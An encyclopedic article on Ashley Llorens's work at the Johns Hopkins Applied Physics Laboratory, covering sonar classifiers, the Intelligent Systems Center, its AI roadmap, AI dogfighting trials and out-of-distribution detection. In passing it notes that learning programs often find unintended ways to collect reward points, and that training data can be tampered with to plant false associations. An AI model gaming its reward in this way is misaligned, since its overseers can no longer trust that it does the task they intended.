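# Ashley Llorens at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: autonomous systems and trustworthy AI

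## Llorens, the laboratory and the Intelligent Systems Center

Ashley Llorens is an electrical engineer who worked from 2003 to 2021 at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a non-profit research laboratory in Laurel, Maryland, that mainly serves the US government. He began by working on software that recognizes underwater sounds. Later he became the founding chief of APL's Intelligent Systems Center, which does research in artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and neuroscience. He is now an executive at Microsoft.

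Llorens's years at APL matter to the debate about trustworthy AI, which is about when people have good reason to rely on a machine's judgment. Much of that debate concerns software that a person consults and can overrule, but an unmanned undersea vehicle may be out of contact with its operators when its software identifies a sound. The people who send it out must decide beforehand whether to trust it, using whatever evidence the laboratory and the test range can supply.

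Llorens came to the subject through signal processing, the extraction of information from measurements such as sound or radar. Dexter (2017), *Alumnus finds simultaneous successes*, describes how he earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and a master's in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. He spent summers as an intern at APL through a fellowship. He had planned to get a doctorate, he said, "but I really enjoyed the internship, so I got lured away." APL hired him in 2003 as a machine learning and signal processing engineer. He was also making hip-hop records under the name SoulStice, and his Sonicbids musician profile, *SoulStice*, lists his day job as managing passive sonar automation projects for the Navy.

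### The laboratory and its sponsors

APL is a research division of Johns Hopkins University, founded in 1942 during World War II. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists it as one of fifteen University-Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs). A UARC is a non-profit organization, attached to a university, that maintains particular engineering skills the department expects to need for decades. Each UARC has a primary sponsor that approves all its work and reviews it every five years. APL's primary sponsor is the Navy. In return for this long-term relationship, a UARC accepts limits on its other business so that it can advise the government without a commercial conflict of interest.

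The status brings no block grant. According to slides from the Department of Defense (2022), the offices that want a piece of work pay for it out of their regular budgets. The Department of War, the current name for the Department of Defense, gives APL most of its work without competition, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Partnerships*. GovCon Wire reported in August 2022 that the Navy had awarded APL a contract worth up to $10.6 billion over ten years. APL also receives money from NASA, the intelligence agencies and civilian departments, and Johns Hopkins APL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports 190 government sponsors in the fiscal year. APL's internal research program gives seed funding to ideas that no sponsor has yet commissioned.

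These arrangements affect how much weight to give what APL and its staff publish about trustworthy AI. The laboratory has agreed not to compete with industry, which removes one motive for overstating what a system can do. But most of its income comes from the armed forces that want the systems, so it is not a disinterested observer.

### Learning and autonomy

Machine learning means setting a program's behavior from data instead of writing out every rule. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, such as ten thousand recordings each labeled "submarine" or "not submarine." A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. People hope the program will then label new recordings correctly, which depends on those recordings resembling the old ones. Reinforcement learning uses no labeled answers. The program acts, receives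 a numerical reward for the result, and shifts over many trials toward actions that earn more reward.

An autonomous system has authority, delegated by people, to act within specific bounds, and it need not learn anything. One example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which APL helped to develop from the early 1970s. It corrects its own course by comparing altimeter readings with elevation maps stored on board. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Artificial Intelligence*, APL engineers also wrote algorithms to predict which stretches of ground would give a correct match, so planners could know in advance where the missile's navigation would be reliable. Such prediction is much harder when a program's behavior comes from training data, because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

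### Rare sounds and small computers

In the 2000s, Llorens worked on supervised learning software for autonomous vehicles. In *Advanced classification techniques for real-time signals in resource-constrained systems*, Peacock, Barsic and Llorens (2008) studied how to classify the data these vehicles collect, focusing on unmanned undersea vehicles. They named three difficulties: the sounds of interest are very rare within a very large collection; no single measurement, or "feature," identifies a target, so a reliable classifier has to combine many weak ones; and the onboard computer has limited resources.

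They started with the large-margin classifier, whose best-known kind is the support vector machine. It treats each recording as a point in space, with one coordinate for each measurement, which might be the energy in a frequency band or the length of the sound. Training is a search for a boundary with the targets on one side and everything else on the other. Many boundaries may do this. The large-margin method picks the one that leaves the widest empty strip between the two groups, so that a new target sounding slightly different from the recorded ones still has a fair chance of landing on the correct side.

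Rarity spoils the ordinary version of this. Suppose 10 recordings in 10,000 contain a target. A program that never reports one is right 99.9% of the time, and useless. Peacock and colleagues added a penalty term to correct the imbalance. They described it in words only, so the formula here is the standard textbook one and APL's own may have differed. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimize

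½‖w‖² + C₊ Σ ξᵢ (over the targets) + C₋ Σ ξᵢ (over everything else)

The classifier scores a recording x as f(x) = w·x + b and reports a target when the score is positive. The empty strip has width 2/‖w‖, so keeping the first term small keeps the strip wide. Each ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) measures how badly training example i violates the strip, where yᵢ is +1 for a target and −1 for anything else. The unweighted method uses one constant C for both sums. With two constants, the designer can make a missed target count more than a false alarm. A common choice sets C₊/C₋ to the ratio of non-targets to targets, here 9,990 to 10, so one missed target weighs as much as 999 equally bad false alarms. The data can't establish that 999 is the right number. People have to decide how many false alarms an operator should put up with to catch one more target, and that decision is built into the classifier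 before the vehicle enters the water.

The second modification dealt with the small computer. When the boundary is curved, a support vector machine scores a new sound by comparing it with stored training examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

K measures how alike two recordings are, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to example i. Only examples with a non-zero αᵢ, called "support vectors," affect the result. Each incoming sound must be compared with every support vector, so reducing their number from 5,000 to 50 cuts the work a hundredfold. Peacock and colleagues used an iterative training algorithm to produce a sparse solution, one with few non-zero weights, matched to a given amount of computing power.

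Their third change was "featureless" classification, in which the classifier received data with little or no reduction to hand-picked measurements. They argued that this could make the classifier more robust and cheaper to develop. The approach also suited a problem in which no single measurement was decisive.

The evidence for this is modest. Peacock and colleagues demonstrated the techniques on well-studied public data that they considered representative of what such a vehicle would encounter, and their one-page abstract contains no error rates. These results cannot show how well the classifier would perform in a particular stretch of sea.

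### Simulating the sea

The next paper, with Llorens as first author, is about that gap. *Enhancing passive automation performance using an acoustic propagation simulation* (Llorens, Philip and colleagues, 2009) starts from the observation that a vessel met at sea can sound different from the recordings of it. Passive sonar only listens, and the sound it receives depends on the positions of the source and receiver, the water and seabed between them, and the arrangement of the receiving sensors. Recordings are scarce and cover few of the possible combinations.

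The remedy was to manufacture the missing ones. Llorens and colleagues took high-quality recordings of vessels as input, and chose a geometry and an environment. They then computed how the sound would have changed on its way through that water, using what acousticians call a normal mode method. In shallow water, low-frequency sound bounces between the surface and the bottom and settles into a limited number of vertical patterns, or modes, each of which travels outward at its own speed. In the textbook approximation, the pressure at range r and depth z from a source at depth zₛ is proportional to

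Σₘ ψₘ(zₛ) ψₘ(z) exp(i kₘ r) / √(kₘ r)

where ψₘ is the shape of mode m and kₘ its horizontal wavenumber, which fixes how fast its phase advances with distance. A deeper source excites the modes in different proportions. A greater range changes how they add up or cancel, and a different seabed changes the modes themselves. One recording can in this way yield many versions of the same vessel, as heard under a broad range of coastal conditions.

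The output was a set of signals with the correct timing for each sensor in a towed array, the long line of underwater microphones that a ship or submarine pulls behind it. Llorens and colleagues used these signals to supplement the scarce recordings for training and testing the sonar software.

Simulation helps only with the differences it includes. It cannot supply a vessel nobody has recorded, because the method starts from a recording. If one simulator produces both the training and the test data, an error in its model of the seabed would affect both, and the test would not reveal it. To catch such errors, the test needs recordings of real encounters that were not used in training.

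The mismatch between training data and the conditions of use later became central to what Llorens said about AI in general. It was explicit in the 2009 paper and less direct in 2008, when it appeared in the concern for robustness and the attempt to make a classifier work when targets are as rare as they are in practice.

### The center and its robot teams

APL established the Intelligent Systems Center in 2015, with Llorens as its first chief. He directed its research in AI, robotics and neuroscience, according to the biography in MIT Technology Review's *Ashley Llorens*. The center combines these fields because APL uses "intelligent system" to mean an agent that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do, acts within a framework of acceptable actions, and teams with people and other machines on a mission that humans have set. Such an agent needs machine learning to perceive and decide,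 and robotics to act. Neuroscience provides ideas for algorithms and is used in devices that connect the nervous system directly to machines. The center is also responsible for the laboratory's AI strategy, including the 2020 technology roadmap.

One line of work was robot teams, which Llorens (2020) presented under the heading "Humans at a distance" in an August 2020 talk, *Intelligent Systems at Johns Hopkins APL*. His maritime examples paired crewed vessels with unmanned boats and aircraft, some nearby and some beyond the line of sight, and included automatic target recognition for clearing mines. Distance makes delegation necessary because a person who cannot see the robot or reach it quickly cannot approve each step. The center's project list in Johns Hopkins APL's *News* includes several related projects from his time as chief, such as software developed with the Army that lets a toppled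 robot right itself, and a part in CODE, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for unmanned aircraft that cooperate when communications are poor. Llorens's documented role in the robot work was to direct it and present it publicly, and credit for the engineering belongs to his colleagues.

### Reconnaissance Blind Chess

His part in Reconnaissance Blind Chess is easier to trace. The game is chess in which players cannot see their opponent's pieces. Before each move, a player chooses a three-by-three block of squares and sees what is there, but the opponent does not find out where the player looked. A player wins by capturing the king and, unlike in ordinary chess, may pass. Richardson (2019) explained in *Reconnaissance Blind Chess (RBC)* that APL wanted an unclassified test problem that outsiders could work on and that shared the structure of military reconnaissance, where a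 commander has few sensors and must act on incomplete information.

White can open with any of 20 moves or pass, so Black faces 21 possible boards. In Richardson's example, one look rules out eight, leaving 13. Then Black moves, White replies unseen, and the possibilities multiply again. In game theory, an information set is all the situations that fit what a player has observed. Using games that one program played against itself, Richardson estimated that a player faced 653 possible boards on average. Adding uncertainty about what the opponent knows raised the estimate to about 1.3 × 10⁶⁶.

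Llorens was the third author of the underlying analysis, *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2018). The researchers set programs with different ways of looking and moving against each other and tracked how the information sets grew. They found the game comparable in size to Go. One program in this line of work chose where to look by assuming that its opponent moved like Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program. It narrowed the possibilities well when the opponent did move that way. Richardson concluded from this that players should vary their strategy if the opponent may know it. The result also illustrates another form of the sonar problem, since the program's good performance depended on an assumption that an adversary could break.

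APL staff tried the game first, in an internal challenge where programs from fourteen teams across the laboratory played 6,150 games. Two human players then beat the winning program 8 to 4. Reinforcement learning had recently mastered ordinary chess and Go, but adapting it to this game was hard because those methods rely on the player seeing the whole board. By March 2019, Richardson could report early success only on a simplified endgame with a few pieces.

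*The First International Competition in Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Gardner, Lowman and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest of 22 programs held with the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a leading meeting on machine learning. Llorens was fourth of the paper's fifteen authors. He was also first author of a 2018 paper on the game for a NATO meeting about AI in military decisions. Andrew Newman led the 2016 papers that introduced the game, and Llorens is not listed as an author on them, so the record supports calling him a contributor and organizer, not the inventor.

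Llorens left the laboratory in 2021 to join Microsoft as a distinguished scientist, and now runs the Microsoft Research Accelerator, according to Microsoft's *Ashley Llorens*. He stayed involved in the chess project and helped organize its 2022 competition. The center he started now works on generative AI for government missions, robots, neural interfaces and AI that keeps working in uncertain and hostile conditions, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Intelligent Systems Center*.

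## The framework and roadmap for intelligent systems

While Llorens was running the Intelligent Systems Center, APL's leaders decided that AI could transform most of the laboratory's technical work and that they needed a plan for it. The resulting *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* appeared in January 2020. It lists fifty team members, with Llorens as team lead and eight others as sub-team leads. He therefore shares responsibility for its judgments with the team, though its framework closely matches what he had said in public the year before.

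The framework starts from APL's definition of an intelligent system as an agent that perceives, decides, acts and teams, and adds a requirement of trust. People must have an appropriate level of confidence that the system will perform as designed and behave ethically. Sorting photographs into cats and everything else requires a program to perceive and decide, but probably not to act. The team counted such a program as AI but hesitated to call it an intelligent system, although it could be part of one.

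### A robot in a building

Llorens gave an example in *Applying AI Safety & Ethics Today with Ashley Llorens & Francesca Rossi* (2019), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In his example, the police suspect that hostile people are in a building and send in a team of robots so that no officer has to go first.

One of these robots must first perceive, which means working out the state of the world from imperfect observations. Its vision software may be very accurate on 200 kinds of object and still encounter something of another kind. The robot also has to judge from partial glimpses whether a person is friendly.

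The robot must then decide what to do by estimating how different sequences of actions would change the situation. A chess program can calculate this because the rules fix the result of every move, but no rules determine how a frightened person will react when the robot opens a door.

Acting requires a robot to reason about physics and geometry, such as whether it fits through a doorway, and to choose actions its operators consider acceptable. Teaming requires it to keep track of what the other robots are about to do and whether the human operator is too busy to answer a question. The robot must also allow for opponents who are trying to mislead it.

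Errors in one of these steps carry into the later ones. If the robot mistakes a resident for an attacker, even a faultless planner will choose the wrong action. This is a good reason to make trust the foundation of the whole framework, as the team did, instead of a final check on the finished machine.

The team also listed four means by which a system does these things, in order of increasing sophistication. The first, pattern recognition, lets the robot identify a door in a camera image. The second, knowledge representation and reasoning, lets it conclude that there is another room behind the door. The third, self-evaluation and self-guided learning, would let it notice that it recognizes doors badly in smoke, and practice. The fourth, creativity and innovation, might mean getting past a blocked door in a way that none of its designers had thought of. The team listed abilities rather than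 particular techniques so that the plan would stay useful as techniques changed.

### Four directions of research

The roadmap has four "technology vectors," or long-term directions of research. Its text defines the near term as zero to three years, but its summary table gives one to three years.

| Technology vector | Near term (to about 2023) | Mid term (about 2023 to 2030) | Long term (after 2030) |
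|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous perception | Reason with a model of the world; learn where to direct attention | Reason about people and other machines; predict their behavior | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise; learn by exploring |
| Superhuman decision-making and autonomous action | Use learning from data to select and perform behaviors | Plan and act across networks of many machines | Reason and act strategically over long periods |
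| Human-machine teaming at the speed of thought | Rely on human support, shared world models and labeled data | Interact through natural language and demonstration | Rely mainly on human intent, inferred through shared cognition |
| Safe and assured operation | Assured components and architectures | Assured groups of machines that withstand attack | Goal alignment, sensitivity to risk, ethical and moral reasoning |

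A project is meant to take a vertical slice of this table, using the most advanced capabilities available at the time in all four rows. For example, a drone built in 2026 should combine the best decision-making and assurance available that year. However, the rows may advance at different speeds.

### Scripts or direct control

The roadmap uses drones to explain why better performance and greater trust can conflict. Many robots follow a finite state machine, which is a list of situations with a scripted behavior for each and rules for switching between them. A drone might have separate scripts for patrol, attack and escape. Such rules work badly when a mission changes in ways their designers did not foresee, so the team wanted programs that learn from data which behavior to select. The designer still has to decide which behaviors the program may choose from.

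At one extreme, the program could choose from a short list of scripted maneuvers. With five maneuvers lasting ten seconds each, a one-minute flight has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, few enough for a computer to simulate every one from a given starting position. At the other extreme, the program could work the throttle, stick and rudder itself. With four control inputs, ten settings for each and ten decisions a second, the same minute has 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences.

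Direct control can in principle reproduce any script, so the best directly controlled flight scores at least as high as the best scripted one. But training may never find the best directly controlled flight, because there are so many more flights to search.

Trust is also harder to establish when a program controls the aircraft directly than when it chooses among five scripts. Engineers can test the scripts one at a time, and operators can learn to recognize them. The program may still attack when it should escape, but it can only do what the scripts allow. Direct control has no such limit, and it is attractive partly because it may produce flying that nobody anticipated. Johns Hopkins APL's roadmap included this kind of behavior as a long-term aim. People would give a system general guidance, and it would find solutions that they could not have programmed into it. The team acknowledged that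 the resulting behavior would be a challenge as well as an opportunity.

### People and machines as a team

Llorens said in the podcast that "every machine is part of some human workflow," a line he credited to Matt Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. His example was a distant space probe, which makes the measurements while scientists on Earth make the discovery. Llorens, Hahn and colleagues (2021) made the related point in *Future Defining Innovations* that no system is fully autonomous, because its authority always comes from people.

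This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much a person can do once the machine is at work. The spacecraft examples in the same article show how little that may be. APL's MESSENGER probe would have overheated within 30 minutes if it had turned its sunshade away from the Sun while orbiting Mercury. The Parker Solar Probe has 10 seconds to recover from a similar error. Sending a message to a probe at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and getting a reply would take 11.5 days. The people in these workflows therefore have to do most of their work beforehand, when they write the rules and set the limits.

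Where people and machines do work side by side, the roadmap team's first step was a shared world model. A world model is a program's record of the things around it and how they relate to each other. If the operator of the search robot thinks in rooms and doors but the robot stores only distances to surfaces, the robot could not follow an order to search the room behind the kitchen. If both use a map of rooms and doors, the robot can follow the order and the operator can see where it has been. Developers can also build in what people already know, such as that doors lead to other rooms, instead of relying only on labeled pictures.

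A world model could also include things that are out of sight. If a person steps behind a wall, the robot should keep a set of guesses about where that person is. Psychologists call this object permanence, and children learn it in their first year. In January 2020, the roadmap team judged that deep learning was not yet capable of this level of inference and made it a near-term goal.

A good teammate must also work out what others intend. In the roadmap's example, a camera sees someone carrying an empty water bottle, and the software predicts that the person will walk to the water fountain. This is a guess based on past behavior, and the person may instead be looking for a recycling bin. Llorens and colleagues described two APL projects on intent, one that measured it directly in the brain and another that had to infer it.

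### The Modular Prosthetic Limb

The Modular Prosthetic Limb is a robotic arm and hand that APL developed for DARPA's Revolutionizing Prosthetics program. Electrodes record activity in the parts of the brain that control movement, machine learning software translates the signals into an intended movement, and the limb carries it out.

Hotson, McMullen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Individual finger control of the Modular Prosthetic Limb*. Their subject was a man with epilepsy whose doctors had placed a sheet of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain to locate the source of his seizures. He moved his fingers on cue while the researchers mapped which electrodes responded. They then built a classifier that first detected whether any finger was moving and then identified which one. When he moved a finger, the software tried to move the same finger on the artificial hand.

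The first step had a balanced accuracy of 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second step identified the right finger 76% of the time at the start of a movement, compared with 20% for guessing. The signals for the ring and little fingers were hard to tell apart, and treating those two fingers as one raised its accuracy to 88%, compared with 25% for guessing.

These are good results for a narrow kind of intent. One man chose among five fingers, and he produced the training signals with a working hand, which an amputee lacks. The roadmap's long-term goal is for machines to infer much more complex intentions, preferably without surgery. Finger control shows that machines can read the brain's signals for movement, but it gives little evidence about whether they could read a plan or a wish.

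### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The second project was DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which aimed to build an autopilot for dogfights, the close-range battles between fighter aircraft. DARPA wanted software to do the maneuvering while the pilot supervised several aircraft. For that to work, the pilot has to know what the autopilot can do, and the autopilot needs some model of what the pilot and commander intend.

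DARPA first held a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) described APL's part in it. APL built the simulator, wrote practice opponents, ran the events and evaluated the eight competing teams' programs. The training software came from a project in APL's Force Projection Sector, which was separate from Llorens's center. His center hosted the broadcast of the final. White had also been on the roadmap team.

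The practice opponents ranged from fixed scripts to learned control. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a constant speed. "BUD FSM" was a finite state machine that recognized the stage of the fight and chose a scripted response. Such an opponent could brake sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, making the enemy fly past. "AlphaMav0" used reinforcement learning without human examples.

The program trained through self-play, in which its newest version fought stored copies of earlier versions and met the stronger ones more often. Once the newest version won often enough, the software stored a copy of it as another opponent, and training continued. The fights were simplified at first and gradually became more like the real task. DeMay and colleagues preferred this to giving the program extra points for moves that experts considered good, because programs often find unintended ways to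 collect such points.

The winning program came from Heron Systems, a Maryland company with about 30 employees, according to TWZ's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight With Human Fighter* (2020). In the final, on August 20, 2020, it beat Lockheed Martin's program by 16 kills to 4. It then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger," a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew using a virtual reality headset. The program won all five fights, with 15 valid gun attacks to the pilot's zero.

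The simulation left out much of what makes air combat difficult. Hunt noted in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that each side had one aircraft and one gun, with no missiles, radar, wingmen, fuel worries or rules of engagement. The program also had its opponent's exact position at every moment. DeMay and colleagues themselves called this unrealistic, and in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program manager called the match a "limited environment."

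A Navy squadron commander, writing in TWZ's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, added that the human pilot felt none of the crushing forces of a tight turn, which helped the pilot. The commander was most struck by the program's accurate head-on gun attacks. Training rules forbid pilots to practice these because the aircraft may collide, so few pilots have the habit. Nothing kept the program from using them. This fits the roadmap's argument about direct control, because the program found a tactic that human pilots rarely use and that people would have good reason to worry about in a real aircraft.

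Llorens and colleagues cited the 5–0 result to illustrate how a human-machine team could achieve superhuman performance. It is weak evidence for that, because the match involved no such team. It tested how well a machine could fly and shoot against a human in those conditions.

### From simulation to flight

The next stage was more relevant to teaming. In February 2021 APL hosted simulated fights in which two friendly aircraft worked together against one enemy and carried missiles as well as guns. APL also advised on an attempt to measure trust. Test pilots sat in the back of a jet trainer, wearing sensors that recorded their physical reactions, while a pilot in front played the AI.

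DARPA and the Air Force then moved the software to the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 used as a flying test bed. Johns Hopkins APL reports that it wrote both the framework that connects each team's program to the aircraft and some of the programs that flew it. The simulated fights had no rule against breaking the airplane by overloading its structure. The engineers added one before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

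The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the AI flew against a crewed F-16, first defensively and then nose to nose, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

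This was a real advance on the 2020 simulation, because the software was now flying a physical aircraft near another one. The flights provide less evidence about reliability. Even if all 21 had been dogfights, a program that failed on 13% of its flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 21 without a failure. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights did not all test the same program. Officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, so outsiders cannot tell how well the AI fought.

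### The forecasts in 2026

The roadmap's near-term goal for decision-making was for systems to choose actions by learning from data. The X-62A met this goal almost exactly on schedule when it flew under the control of machine learning in December 2022, about a month before the near term ended.

Natural language was a roadmap goal for 2023 to 2030, and its general form arrived at the start of that period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and giving computers instructions in ordinary sentences soon became routine. The roadmap team had expected industry and universities to supply most of this ability, and thought APL's task would be to adapt it to particular missions, where the right machine has to take the right action in response to an operator's instruction.

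AI in air combat has also begun to work with less perfect information than it had in 2020. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI programs made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising.

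Teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft is less advanced. Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A fighter has flown alongside F-35s, but flying in the same airspace does not require either side to understand what the other intends. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported in September that the company was still working toward a true demonstration of teaming.

Progress has fallen furthest behind the roadmap in assurance, where the near-term goal was assured components and architectures by about 2023. In April 2024 the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, Colonel James Valpiani, told reporters that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft to fly under the control of machine learning. Safety pilots still fly aboard the X-62A, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (October 2026).

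## Uncertainty, testing and trust

In 2019 the interviewer for the Future of Life Institute podcast asked Llorens what he saw as the biggest gaps in AI safety and ethics. His answer centered on uncertainty. A real machine has only imperfect observations, and Llorens wanted to know how the structure of that uncertainty should affect both whether the machine works correctly and what ethical choices it makes. Discussions of machine ethics often specify a situation and ask what the machine should do in it. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one, and everyone knows where the tracks lead and who is standing on them.

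Suppose a search robot has a rule never to force a door with a person behind it. If its sensors indicate a 10% chance that someone is there, the rule does not settle whether the robot may push. Somebody has to decide how small the chance must be and check that when the robot reports 10%, a person is there about one time in ten. Similar problems arise when a machine predicts the effects of its actions or guesses what a teammate intends, so Llorens applied the point about uncertainty to all four steps of APL's framework. A rule is of little use if the machine cannot tell when it applies, but handling uncertainty is not enough for safety, because a machine that perceives everything correctly can still pursue a goal nobody wanted.

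### The stuffed unicorn

Llorens's clearest example was ISaaC, a humanoid research robot that students at APL had built from 3D-printed parts. In The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Scientists at Work* (2019), a podcast recorded at the laboratory, ISaaC's software identified objects on a table, including a cup, a teddy bear and a toy taxi. It gave each object one of about 100 or 200 labels and a confidence between 0 and 1. The host asked whether a stuffed unicorn, which was not among the training examples, would get a question mark. Llorens replied that "a question mark would be progress", since the software would probably choose the closest label it had. He answered "You would hope" when the host suggested that the confidence would at least be low, perhaps 0.1.

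ISaaC's software was a closed-set classifier, a program that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of categories. Such a program usually computes a score for each category and turns the scores into confidence numbers with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score for category i and pᵢ is the confidence in it. Suppose a robot has only three labels and gives a toy unicorn scores of 4 for "bear," 1 for "cup" and 0 for "car." The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The confidence in "bear" is therefore 54.6/58.3, or 0.94.

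This number measures how much better "bear" fits than "cup" or "car," even if none of them fits well. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would also give 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The three confidences must add up to 1, so the robot can't assign any confidence to "none of these." An engineer could have the robot show a question mark whenever its highest confidence is below 0.5. That would flag objects that resemble several categories about equally, but the robot would still label this unicorn a bear.

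Llorens called the ability to say "I don't know" a sign of intelligence, and compared a machine without it to a person who speaks beyond their expertise. ISaaC also had a more flexible mode, in which it described objects with words that people had used for similar ones. It described the teddy bear as brown, hairy and something that "makes you happy." Llorens said it would say the same of a diaper, because of the association with babies. The larger vocabulary let the robot describe new objects, but it was still matching patterns without reasoning about the objects.

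### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call inputs from outside the training data "out-of-distribution" and have proposed many ways to detect them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on known categories is the wrong tool for detecting them. A program that learns to separate cats from dogs does not need to learn what separates both from airplanes. If an airplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the program may confidently label it a cat or a dog. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the dog images' features were from those of the training images. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

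An obvious fix is to add a category for "something else." Li and colleagues trained a program on keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. The program then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice. The extra category works if designers can roughly predict what unfamiliar objects will look like, but they seldom can for a robot entering an unknown building. Larger models do better, but on a hard set of images, no method using the features of the largest model tested could get the error down to 5%.

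In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured the problem in a setting close to industrial use. They took 3.1 million images of foods and other small objects in a sorting machine and compared 22 detection methods. On familiar foods, their classifiers were 93% to 96% accurate and gave reliable confidence scores. The researchers then set each detector to keep 95% of the familiar items and tested it on unfamiliar foods. A detector based on softmax confidence let 69% of the unfamiliar foods through, and the best method let through 36%. Throwing away 5% of good food is usually unacceptable, so the researchers also tried keeping 99%, which raised the figures to 88% and 55%. In an almond-sorting task, one classifier using the best method accepted 58% of cigarette butts, even with the looser setting.

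Many newer vision systems have no fixed list of categories. A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text and can compare a picture with any phrase, so it could probably name a stuffed unicorn. According to *OODBench* (2026), the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined for such models. In *What Remains OOD?* (2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues tested 37 of these models, released up to 2025, on pictures of 560 concepts. The best model recognized 79.8% of the pictures in the full set and 59.6% in a harder subset. Models from 2025 averaged 52.4% on the harder subset, barely above the 51.4% for 2024 models.

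To calculate these percentages, Luo and colleagues counted a concept as recognized when the match between picture and phrase exceeded a threshold set separately for each model, so a failure does not mean that a chat assistant would name the object wrongly. They also chose the harder pictures partly because an older model matched them poorly. Still, the results show that vision-language models can fail to recognize concepts even without a fixed list of labels. An operator could at least read ISaaC's list, whereas nobody has a list of what a vision-language model can recognize.

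### Teaching and final exams

In an essay for The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Learning Curve* (2020), Llorens described such failures as problems of teaching. He argued that machines were beginning to learn faster than people could guide the learning or assess its outcome, and he cited fatal accidents with self-driving cars. When a program learns from labeled pictures instead of written rules, people still shape the result through their choice of pictures, labels and algorithm, often without meaning to.

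Llorens gave the example of a program that recognizes vehicles in Chicago. If developers take all their pictures on one sunny day, the data will be biased toward that light and those camera positions. Llorens judged bias by whether it suited the task and did not consider it bad in itself. A program that works in Chicago may fail in the country, where there are tractors on the road. If every sedan in the pictures were red, the program would learn to treat red as a sign of a sedan. Somebody could also plant a false association by tampering with the training data, and the program would lack the common sense to notice. Llorens thought more varied data would help but never fully solve the problem.

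Llorens asked what "final exams" a system should have to pass before people trust it to drive a car or perform surgery. The comparison is useful, but exams are weaker evidence about machines than about people. A student who can identify a red sedan can almost certainly identify a blue one. The Chicago program could identify every red sedan correctly using only the color, and the examiners would discover this only if they included a blue one.

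Llorens saw some hope in research that combined learning with knowledge of language, geometry and physics. A program that could report that a truck was "missing a tire" might be easier to question and correct. Other researchers thought progress required imitating the brain more closely, but he doubted that people could ever understand, test or trust a program that complex. Vision-language models can now produce descriptions like the one he wanted. But they learned to do so mainly from huge collections of pictures and text, so their fluency is not evidence that people can understand how they work.

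### Too much trust and too little

If a machine is reliable only in some conditions, people need to know when to use it. Llorens and colleagues defined over-trust as giving a system tasks it cannot perform reliably, and under-trust as failing to give it tasks when it would clearly do better than the alternative. Over-trust is dangerous and under-trust is wasteful. Calibrated trust avoids both by matching people's reliance on a system to how well it performs in the current conditions.

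In a hypothetical case, a machine identifies boats correctly 95% of the time by day and 70% at night, while a person is right 85% of the time in both. The work is split evenly between day and night.

| Who does the work | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Always the person | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Machine by day, person by night | 95% | 85% | 90% |

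An operator who knew only the machine's overall score of 82.5% would sensibly refuse to use it, and would lose the five points that it could have added. The best policy requires separate figures for day and night. It also requires the operator to know which of the two it is. If the operator judges this correctly with probability q, and uses the machine whenever it seems to be day, the overall success rate is

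90q + 77.5(1 − q) percent

With q = 0.8, this comes to 87.5%. Below q = 0.6, it drops under 85%, and the operator would do better by never using the machine.

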